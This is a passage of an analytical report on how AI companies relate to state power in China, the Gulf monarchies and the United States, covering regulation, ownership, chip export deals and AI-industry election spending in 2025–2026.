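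The party also treats private power as a possible rival. In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai trace this attitude to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when leaders began to see economic risks as threats to the regime. Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, often warned officials about the Soviet collapse. Pearson and colleagues call the resulting system "party-state capitalism", in which the party puts its survival before growth. The property developer Ren Zhiqiang called Xi "a clown" in 2020 and received an 18-year sentence for corruption.

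Like Russia's magnates, Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, invested in the media, buying a newspaper and stakes in social media. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, worried about the company's influence over public opinion, had told it to sell those holdings.

### The party's tools

The party's constitution has long called for a cell in any workplace with more than three party members, but only about 6 percent of private firms had one in 2003. By 2018, 73 percent of non-state firms did, according to Pearson and colleagues. In most businesses these cells do little more than organise study sessions and social events, Asia Times reports. At the internet company NetEase, the party secretary is a vice president, but neither the chief executive nor any board member sits on the party committee, and a manager said the committee had no influence on commercial decisions.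 During two party congresses, though, a team guided by the committee checked NetEase's news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions, so a mostly idle committee can still be useful to the leadership when it wants something.

Golden shares are small state holdings with special rights. In 2016 the party newspaper People's Daily bought 1 percent of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto content. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that golden shares were still limited to social media firms, mainly those offering short videos. The state's director can sometimes also block a merger or share offering, but Zhang warns against exaggerating these directors' power.

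Companies had an incentive to accept a golden share because it helped them get a licence. Video apps need a licence from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and developers need approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Regulators can therefore close a business by refusing permission.

The antitrust authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual sales. In theory the company can appeal, but Zhang finds that Chinese firms are unusually cooperative with regulators, which encourages regulators to go too far. The authorities can also stop an executive from leaving the country, through an exit ban, without charging that person with a crime.

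Finally, the state can decide whether and where a company sells its shares. The ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York in June 2021 against regulators' advice. The Cyberspace Administration then opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. By December, the company had announced it would leave the New York exchange.

### Ant and Alibaba

Jack Ma founded Alibaba in 1999 and controlled its sister company, Ant, which ran the payment app Alipay and arranged loans for the app's users. In June 2020 Ant had about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans outstanding but had put up only about 2 percent of the money. Banks had supplied most of the rest, so they would bear most of the losses while Ant collected fees. The central bank was already worried about private financial empires after scandals at two of them, Anbang and the Tomorrow Group, and had been tightening the rules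 since 2018.

Ant hurried to sell its shares before the rules tightened. It dropped the word "Financial" from its name in July 2020 and presented itself to investors as a technology company. According to Zhang, this helped it reach a valuation of $320 billion, more than that of JPMorgan, the biggest American bank.

On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Group, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality", meaning that they lent only against collateral, and that regulators were holding back innovation. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If the rule had covered all its consumer loans, Ant would have needed about 510 billion yuan of its own money instead of 34 billion. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start,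 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have raised about $34 billion.

Pearson and colleagues attribute the halt of Ant's offering partly to Xi's displeasure at Ma's speech. Zhang rejects the view that the party was simply attacking private business, because regulators had legitimate worries about Ant. The record supports parts of both accounts. The central bank had been drafting tougher rules for months, so the speech did not create the dispute. But regulators had approved the offering only days before Ma spoke, and the leadership's reaction to the speech best explains why they stopped it when they did.

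Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019, for punishing merchants who also sold on rival sites. Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". Competitors such as JD.com had complained about Alibaba for years, but regulators had done little until the leadership's attitude changed.

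In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's voting power would fall from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent, leaving no single person in control. Regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan that July, which seemed to end the campaign. Alibaba and Ant kept their businesses, unlike Yukos, and Ma kept most of his fortune.

In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs and shook his hand. Ma sat in the front row but did not give a speech. By then the property market had crashed, growth was slow, and the AI developer DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention with a cheap and capable model. A week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The party had brought back a man whose company it needed, but he no longer controlled Ant and had stopped criticising regulators in public.

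### What the crackdown cost

Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* puts technology companies' loss in market value at more than $1 trillion. The crackdown caused only part of that loss, since share prices also fell because of the property crisis, strict Covid lockdowns and American threats to expel Chinese companies from New York's exchanges.

Zhang found that Alibaba and DiDi lost a little market share, but hardly any new companies entered, and strict data rules cost small firms proportionately more than large ones. She concludes that the campaign may have entrenched the big companies it was supposed to restrain. It failed as a way to help consumers or start-ups, but was more successful in making executives obedient.

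It also made entrepreneurs more dependent on public money. State-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 percent a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). Their share could have risen without the state investing more. If state-linked investors had kept investing 79 yuan while private investors cut their contribution from 21 yuan to 8, the state-linked share would still have risen to 91 percent (79 ÷ 87). Either way, founders would rely more on state-linked money. The remaining investment went increasingly into chips, AI and other technology the party considers strategic, and less into shopping and entertainment apps.

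### Between laxity and crackdown

Zhang explains the episode by how Chinese officials advance. They answer to their superiors, not to voters, so they try above all to avoid contradicting the leadership. In the 2010s the leadership wanted internet companies to grow, so agencies ignored mergers and complaints. Once the leadership signalled a crackdown in late 2020, every agency wanted to prove its loyalty and win new powers before the others did. Few courts or lawmakers could restrain them, and they went too far. Investors fled, the economy suffered, and officials became cautious again.

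In December 2023 China's video game regulator published draft rules that it apparently considered routine. Share prices fell so sharply that other agencies became careful even with small announcements.

A company can easily mistake a period of lax regulation for a lasting bargain. Ant had powerful investors, friendly regulators and years of official praise, but the authorities still halted its stock market listing in November 2020. Outside observers could also misread light regulation of AI firms. Zhang predicted in 2024 that regulators would do too little about large AI firms because the leadership wanted them to grow. If she is right, light regulation reflects what the leadership wants for now and is only weak evidence that the firms have captured anyone in government.

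### AI firms in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the government has mostly let AI developers compete freely at home while making it harder for their people and technology to leave. Early in 2026 it began restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reports relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. *La Chine a étendu les restrictions de voyage à l'étranger*, a French account of the same measures, adds that Beijing plans to extend the list of people affected. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the list covers.

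Meta's purchase of Manus was one reason for the restrictions. Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by an American investor, laid off its staff in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to reverse the purchase. By June 2026 Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again.

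China had blocked a sale between a Singapore company and Meta, which is based in California. It could do so partly because Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, roughly a tenth of its revenue, and because the Singapore company's founders came from China and presumably had family there. A firm that wants to escape the party's control would have to leave China before it has anything the party values, and some young researchers may now leave that early.

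State money gives the party another hold on developers. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the company's investors. But *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that founder Liang Wenfeng kept control by putting up much of the money himself when DeepSeek raised funds in June 2026. Liang had made a fortune running a hedge fund, and a founder without that wealth would have had to give up more control.

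On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and behind agents that serve national defence or core government work (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet, but a company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public, which protects the open-weight models that Chinese companies are known for. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country (Yicai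 Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)).

These exemptions let developers keep most of their foreign business, so the government seems to have weighed their interests. The government still decides which of their products count as state secrets.

### How much influence firms have

Companies have the most influence over local officials, who need their taxes and jobs. Zhou Jiangyong ran the party in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, until investigators detained him in August 2021. The party accused him of supporting the "disorderly expansion of capital", and in 2023 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for taking more than 180 million yuan in bribes. Prosecutors did not charge Alibaba. The case suggests that business can capture a Chinese city's government, but that Beijing can end that capture when it chooses.

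National regulators rely on companies for knowledge. Zhang writes that academics who advise both regulators and companies carry information between them, and that officials increasingly move to jobs in the industry. According to ProMarket, the state also uses large private firms for public tasks, including domestic security. SenseTime, which sells facial recognition to the police, led a group of companies that began drafting the national standard for that technology in 2019, a position from which a firm can shape rules without bribery.

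The rules on generative AI were a clear win for the industry. The Cyberspace Administration's first draft, in April 2023, required developers to ensure that training data were true and accurate. After companies complained, the final version three months later required them only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted any system not offered to the public. Within two weeks of the rules taking effect, regulators had approved 11 firms.

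Zhang sees this as a victory for the industry, science and planning ministries, which wanted faster growth, over an internet regulator worried about political content. The companies supplied arguments to officials who already agreed with them. No evidence has emerged that any official received a private benefit, so the episode looks like successful lobbying rather than state capture. It also shows that the party is less united than its organisation chart suggests, and that a firm can look for allies among competing ministries.

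Rich businesspeople also sit in the national legislature and its advisory body. In 2018 the Hurun Report, which tracks Chinese wealth, counted 153 very rich members with a combined fortune of about $650 billion. Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, submitted more than 50 proposals, and one led to Internet Plus, a national plan adopted in 2015 to spread internet technology through the economy.

But the legislature has never voted down a government bill. The political scientist Rory Truex found that a seat raised the returns of a deputy's company by about 1.5 percentage points a year, mainly because it impressed customers, banks and officials, not because deputies could change laws. The party also decides who gets a seat, and it left Pony Ma out of the new legislature in 2023. No private entrepreneur belongs to the party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members.

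Some firms have sought protection by selling shares to relatives of senior leaders. Ant's investors included a private equity firm co-founded by a grandson of Jiang Zemin, the former president. The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators examining Ant's ownership were troubled by such investors, some of whom belonged to families that might challenge Xi. A patron can become a liability when another faction is in charge. Protectors in several factions help only while those factions can restrain the leader. Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and has filled the top posts with his allies, so a firm in China now depends on one man's goodwill almost as much as Suharto's cronies did.

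### Could an indispensable firm bargain with the party?

If one Chinese developer pulled far ahead of its domestic rivals, and the armed forces could not match the Americans without it, its founder would have much more bargaining power than Jack Ma had. Stopping Ant's share offering cost investors heavily, but neither the military nor tax collection depended on the offering. If the party disrupted this developer, China might lose ground to the United States, and the party's leaders fear that more than a fall in share prices.

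The founder could probably obtain money, chips, light regulation and protection from rivals. Liang's continued control of DeepSeek suggests that the party will let a talented founder run a strategic company. MERICS's *Party-state capitalism under Xi* judged in 2021 that the party was unlikely to nationalise Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei and would tolerate their dominance if they followed its goals. The party would gain little from formally owning a firm whose managers already obeyed, and state managers might run it worse.

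To rule informally, the firm would have to refuse the party's orders and get away with it. The party would have many chances to prevent this before the firm became indispensable. It could place officials on the board, copy the models, give scarce chips to a competitor or move engineers to a state laboratory. A mass resignation like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would also be much less effective, because the engineers could not go abroad and no Chinese rival would dare hire them against the party's wishes. They might still work badly or stop having good ideas, and an exit ban would not prevent that.

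A dominant AI firm would probably lose its independence sooner than an ordinary firm. The party left Alibaba lightly supervised for almost 20 years because online shopping seemed harmless, but it began restricting AI engineers' travel while DeepSeek was still only one of several good developers. The main uncertainty is whether one company's models could improve so fast that officials did not understand their value for several months. The party might then become dependent on the company before taking such precautions.

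An AI firm absorbed by the state could still gain political power from inside the party. Zhou Yongkang ran the state oil company before he rose to the Politburo Standing Committee in 2007 and took charge of the police and courts. He put former oil colleagues in powerful posts. Xi later had him arrested, and a court jailed him for life in 2015. In 2022, three former executives of state arms and aerospace companies joined the 24-member Politburo. An AI executive who wanted to help govern China would have a better chance as the head of a state company than as an independent billionaire, but would need the party's approval for every promotion.

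## Gulf monarchies that own or finance AI firms

The ruling families of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have owned or controlled their countries' main AI firms from the start, whereas China's leaders brought private technology companies under control after they had grown large. Neither Gulf country has a developer near the frontier, but both have oil money, electricity and empty land, which they use to buy shares in American developers and to host data centres. A firm that captured either state would therefore probably be foreign. Critics in Washington worry more about the reverse, that Gulf money is buying American policy.

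### One family's firms

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi has most of the oil, and its ruling family, the Al Nahyan, provides the federal president, Mohamed bin Zayed. His brother Tahnoon bin Zayed is the national security adviser. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) reports that Tahnoon also chairs the country's sovereign wealth fund and G42, its biggest AI company.

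| Firm | Main owners | Chair | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE, 2018) | Abu Dhabi royal and state investors; Microsoft has a minority stake | Tahnoon bin Zayed | Data centres and AI software |
| MGX (UAE, 2024) | Founded by G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund | Tahnoon bin Zayed | Investing in AI companies |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Data centres and AI models |

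Accounts of who owns MGX differ. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes Tahnoon as its owner, but according to a lawsuit covered in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026), the UAE government created the fund and Tahnoon chairs it. Outsiders can't easily tell the family's money from the state's, and no Emirati court or parliament is likely to make the family explain. As security adviser, Tahnoon can decide that the intelligence services need an AI system, and as G42's chairman he can have the company build it.

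### Why G42 has nobody to capture

G42 has little reason to buy favourable rules from officials, because its chairman is one of the most powerful officials in the country and can ask his brother, the president, to change a rule. G42's managers know more about AI than the ruling family does and could mislead it, which is the danger Hellman and Kaufmann saw in state-owned companies. But the family could dismiss them immediately.

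G42 could matter more in a dispute within the ruling family. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi moved ADQ, a large state holding company that Tahnoon had chaired, into a group chaired by the president's son and heir, Khaled. The president could presumably reassign G42 in the same way. If Tahnoon used G42's surveillance tools to resist, the result would be a succession struggle won by a prince rather than by the company.

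Private owners in Saudi Arabia can lose their companies to the state. In November 2017 Mohammed bin Salman had hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen detained, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh, in what he called an anti-corruption campaign. Most gave up money or property to be released. The detainees included the founder of MBC, the largest Arab broadcaster, and the state ended up with 60 percent of his company. Before 2017 several branches of the royal family shared power, so a businessman could look for a protector in one of them, but a Saudi AI founder now would have to rely on the crown prince alone.

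### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus led by G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such site outside the United States. G42 is building the first gigawatt, a $30 billion project known as Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

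By December 2026 G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was getting them ready for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4 percent of the planned campus's.

American export licences determine how quickly the rest can proceed. A preliminary agreement in 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year for five years, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the others to American companies operating there. Each chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts including cooling, so the full 2.5 million would use about 5 gigawatts, all of the planned capacity. G42's first licence, in November 2025, covered 35,000 chips, which would need about 70 megawatts, around a third of what the two finished buildings can supply. G42 therefore needs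 more licences, or chips its American partners are licensed to import, to fill even those two buildings.

The Commerce Department made the November licence conditional on strict security and reporting requirements because American officials feared that China might get access to the chips. In return for American technology, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 had previously built some of its systems with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The American government thus decided which suppliers the ruling family's own company could use.

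War has added a dependence on military protection. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country, with air defences and some halls underground. G42 said work was going as planned.

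### Who needs whom

OpenAI gets electricity, land and an investor in Abu Dhabi, but it could find all three elsewhere. The one gigawatt there is a tenth of what Stargate originally planned to build in the United States, and in early 2026 OpenAI raised more than $100 billion, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. But the UAE has no other source of chips as good as Nvidia's. Chinese chips are weaker and scarcer, and buying them would endanger the UAE's licences for American chips.

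The UAE also carries much of the risk that falls on the foreign company in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Because the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, the UAE will supply much of the money that cannot be recovered. If OpenAI left, Abu Dhabi would keep the buildings but would need another developer's models and US permission to buy new chips.

The developer's power over the Emirati state will depend on how the government uses the site. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed new agreements in the UAE covering energy, investment and public services.

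Abu Dhabi has prepared an alternative to OpenAI's models. A state research institute has published open-weight models, called Falcon, since 2023, and anyone can download stronger Chinese ones. None matches the best American models, but they could process visas and answer citizens' questions. The security services could also use them for work that OpenAI might refuse, such as monitoring dissidents. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran a messaging app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. OpenAI has more leverage in cyber defence, where Abu Dhabi would want the newest model.

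Saudi Arabia is in a similar position but has less money to spare. Humain received a licence for 35,000 chips on the same day as G42. Al Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reports that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Outside investors would want a return, so the crown prince might find it harder to run Humain purely for his own purposes.

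### Gulf shareholders in American developers

Gulf funds own shares in three leading American developers. MGX joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024 and has since invested again. MGX also bought shares in Elon Musk's xAI, as did Qatar's and Oman's sovereign funds and a Saudi holding company. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, shortly before Musk merged xAI into SpaceX. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds but accepted investment from Qatar's fund in 2025 and from MGX in 2026.

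These stakes are too small to give the Gulf states control. Lee reports that regional funds are discussing taking part in an OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, $30 billion would buy 3 percent of it. The US government can also stop a foreign investor from taking control of an American technology company.

Gulf investors are more likely to gain influence through a developer's hope of further investment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of this in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He had concluded that it would be hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, but thought the implied promise of money in later rounds could give investors soft power. A developer that needs billions every year might hesitate to criticise chip exports to its investors, even if no investor mentions the subject. Nobody has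 published evidence that a Gulf shareholder changed a developer's decision. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing what developers told Congress about chip exports to the Gulf before and after taking the money.

### The stake in the Trump family's company

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Trump, his sons and the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, had founded the company in 2024. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and a company spokesperson confirmed it to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*.

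The Journal reported that the first payment was $250 million. Of this, $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). Senate Banking Democrats say G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

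In May 2025 World Liberty announced a second transaction, in which MGX would invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using World Liberty's new stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated the Trump family's share at about $30 million. In August 2026 The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) cited another Journal report that Tahnoon and other investors also held 49 percent of the company set up to own World Liberty's planned bank.

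The administration meanwhile made several decisions that helped the UAE. In May 2025 it withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped the country's chip imports, and agreed on the campus. That November it licensed chip exports to G42. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee count ten such decisions and suggest a possible "pay to play" scheme.

Everyone accused denies this. World Liberty called any connection with chip policy "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had a role in the deal. A White House spokesperson said Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of the stake, "I don't know about it". A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the envoy took no part in the G42 negotiations but received briefings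 on them.

The sale and the later policy decisions are well documented, but the link between them is inferred from their timing and the people involved in both. Common Dreams reports that The New York Times interviewed more than 75 people about the chip and crypto deals and presented no direct evidence that one depended on the other. It also reports that three ethics lawyers told the newspaper the deals broke long-standing norms.

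Some of the ten decisions are weak evidence. The withdrawn chip rule had applied to most of the world. Regulators dropped a case against Binance three months after dropping one against Coinbase, an American exchange. Humain, which had no reported stake in World Liberty, received the same number of chips as G42. The Trump family's Saudi interests weaken that last comparison, however. A Saudi developer pays to use the Trump name, and in 2021 the Saudi sovereign fund put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner.

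Trump also had public reasons to approve the campus, since the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and to break with Chinese suppliers. As with United Fruit and the 1954 coup, the private and public motives supported the same policy. Records showing that officials had recommended refusing the chips, and that someone connected with World Liberty had intervened, would help distinguish between them. If such records showed that the payment changed the decision, this would be state capture by firms acting for a foreign ruling family.

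In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five senior Democratic senators asked for hearings. Their party takes control of Congress in January 2027 and plans to pursue the matter, according to Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026). In October a shareholder in a rival company sued Trump under the constitutional clause that bars a president from accepting benefits from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without Congress's consent. Henderson reports that no court has yet ruled on the claims. A judge may have to decide whether Tahnoon was spending his own money or his country's.

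### Quick deals and foreign chips

An AI developer that wants to work in Abu Dhabi has to convince a few members of the ruling family, who can also provide the land, electricity and money. The US and UAE governments announced an AI campus there in May 2025, and its first buildings were complete about 19 months later, despite a war. The family can end an agreement just as quickly, but it wants to keep American support, which gives a foreign developer some protection that a local company would not have.

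The bargain could survive Tahnoon's fall, because his relatives would still want the data centre. The American promise is weaker, because a later president could refuse new licences and the chips already installed will be out of date within a few years. Abu Dhabi has good reason to import as many chips as it can while Trump is in office, and to seek support in both American parties.

The Al Nahyan, Abu Dhabi's ruling family, control more money than any AI developer, so a developer is unlikely to win them over with money. It could instead offer models that the family's own engineers can't match, and it would gain most if the security services came to depend on them. Even then, it would have to share its hold over Abu Dhabi with the American government, which could give it the same order that it gave Anthropic in June 2026.

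## United States: elections, lobbying and legislation

Passing a US law requires the consent of far more people than a deal in Abu Dhabi does. An AI developer that wants a law passed normally needs the support of 218 members of the House of Representatives, 60 senators and the president, 279 people in all. Stopping a law is easier, because 41 senators can usually block one by refusing to end debate. A firm may legally pay for election advertising and lobby officeholders, and AI firms and their investors did both in 2026. Their election spending had little visible effect. The effect of their lobbying on the wording of laws is harder to judge.

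### How much money usually buys

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence that the wealthy have more influence over federal policy than ordinary voters. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared the views of Americans in the middle of the income distribution, Americans at the 90th percentile, and 43 powerful interest groups. Once they controlled for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, the views of the middle made almost no difference. A change had an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and a 45 percent chance when four in five did.

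Critics reanalysed the same data. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which the method greatly underestimated the influence of people in the middle. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, pointed out that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of the 185 questions where the two groups disagreed, which is about 98 questions, or 6 percent of the total. Counting majorities also discards information, because it treats 51 percent support the same as 90 percent, but the results give much less support to the claim that the rich rule.

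People at the 90th percentile had a household income of about $146,000, so they were well-paid professionals rather than owners of technology companies. The result for interest groups is more relevant to an AI firm. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups. Even popular policy changes failed more often than they passed, which helps any company that mainly wants to prevent new rules.

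In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked why companies spend so little on politics if money buys policy. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, when the federal budget was about $1.8 trillion. If each dollar donated reliably bought even two dollars of favours, companies should have kept giving until that return disappeared, yet most gave far less than the law allowed. Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, donations had no significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donors were individuals who gave because they enjoyed taking part in politics.

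Two later studies suggest that small donations are less harmless than they seem. Chamon and Kaplan's *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) shows that a group can get its way by threatening to fund a candidate's opponent. If the threat works, the group never spends the money, so researchers see only a small donation. Kalla and Broockman tested donors' access to Congress by having a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Offices told that the visitors were donors were more than three times as likely as the others to send the member of Congress or chief of staff.

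Ansolabehere and colleagues also wrote before 2010, when court rulings led to the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A single donor can now credibly threaten to fund a campaign against a politician.

### Two networks on opposite sides

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

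Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections. Anthropic's donation may still free other donors' money for campaigns, so the condition does not fully separate the company from the election.

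Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's gifts to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors at more than $180 million, and values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. The $79 million that super PACs spent on races is less than 0.01% of either company's value. These firms and their owners could have spent far more, so the old puzzle of why companies spend so little on politics applies to AI as well.

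Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, which lets them reward allies in either party. These were some of their main contests:

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | none reported | Graham lost |
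| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | none reported | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | none reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

### The primary in New York

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first American laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, the group Leading the Future spent money to defeat him as a warning to others. Another group, Public First, spent almost twice as much supporting him. Including other groups' money, outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary that year.

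Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, and both networks had reason to be disappointed. Public First's candidate lost despite its larger budget. Leading the Future had kept Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress, but the industry gained no ally because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The act also remained law, although it had not yet taken effect. Bores told The Intercept that the money had made AI a more prominent issue.

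The attack may still have served as a warning to state legislators that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Election results would not show whether it deterred them, but one could check whether legislators who planned to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026 than colleagues with no such plans. The warning did not work in Illinois, where the governor signed a stricter law than New York's a month after Bores lost.

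### The retreat to safe seats

After the New York primary, the industry became cautious. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had $34 million in the bank.

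In the only close race where the AI industry spent heavily, two super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost by 46.7 to 51.1 percent to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, notes that Graham was not an outstanding champion of AI, and explains that the industry was worried and trying to keep its political allies.

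Spending on safe seats can buy goodwill from people who are certain to be in Congress, and it makes a super PAC look powerful. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. By her count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If it had lost all 18, it could still have claimed 80 percent (74 ÷ 92). White thinks much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the results in competitive races have reduced that fear.

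Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures held on the same day as the midterms. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. Opponents had often chosen where to hold the votes, so the ballot results overstate national hostility, but they still suggest that the industry cannot buy local elections cheaply.

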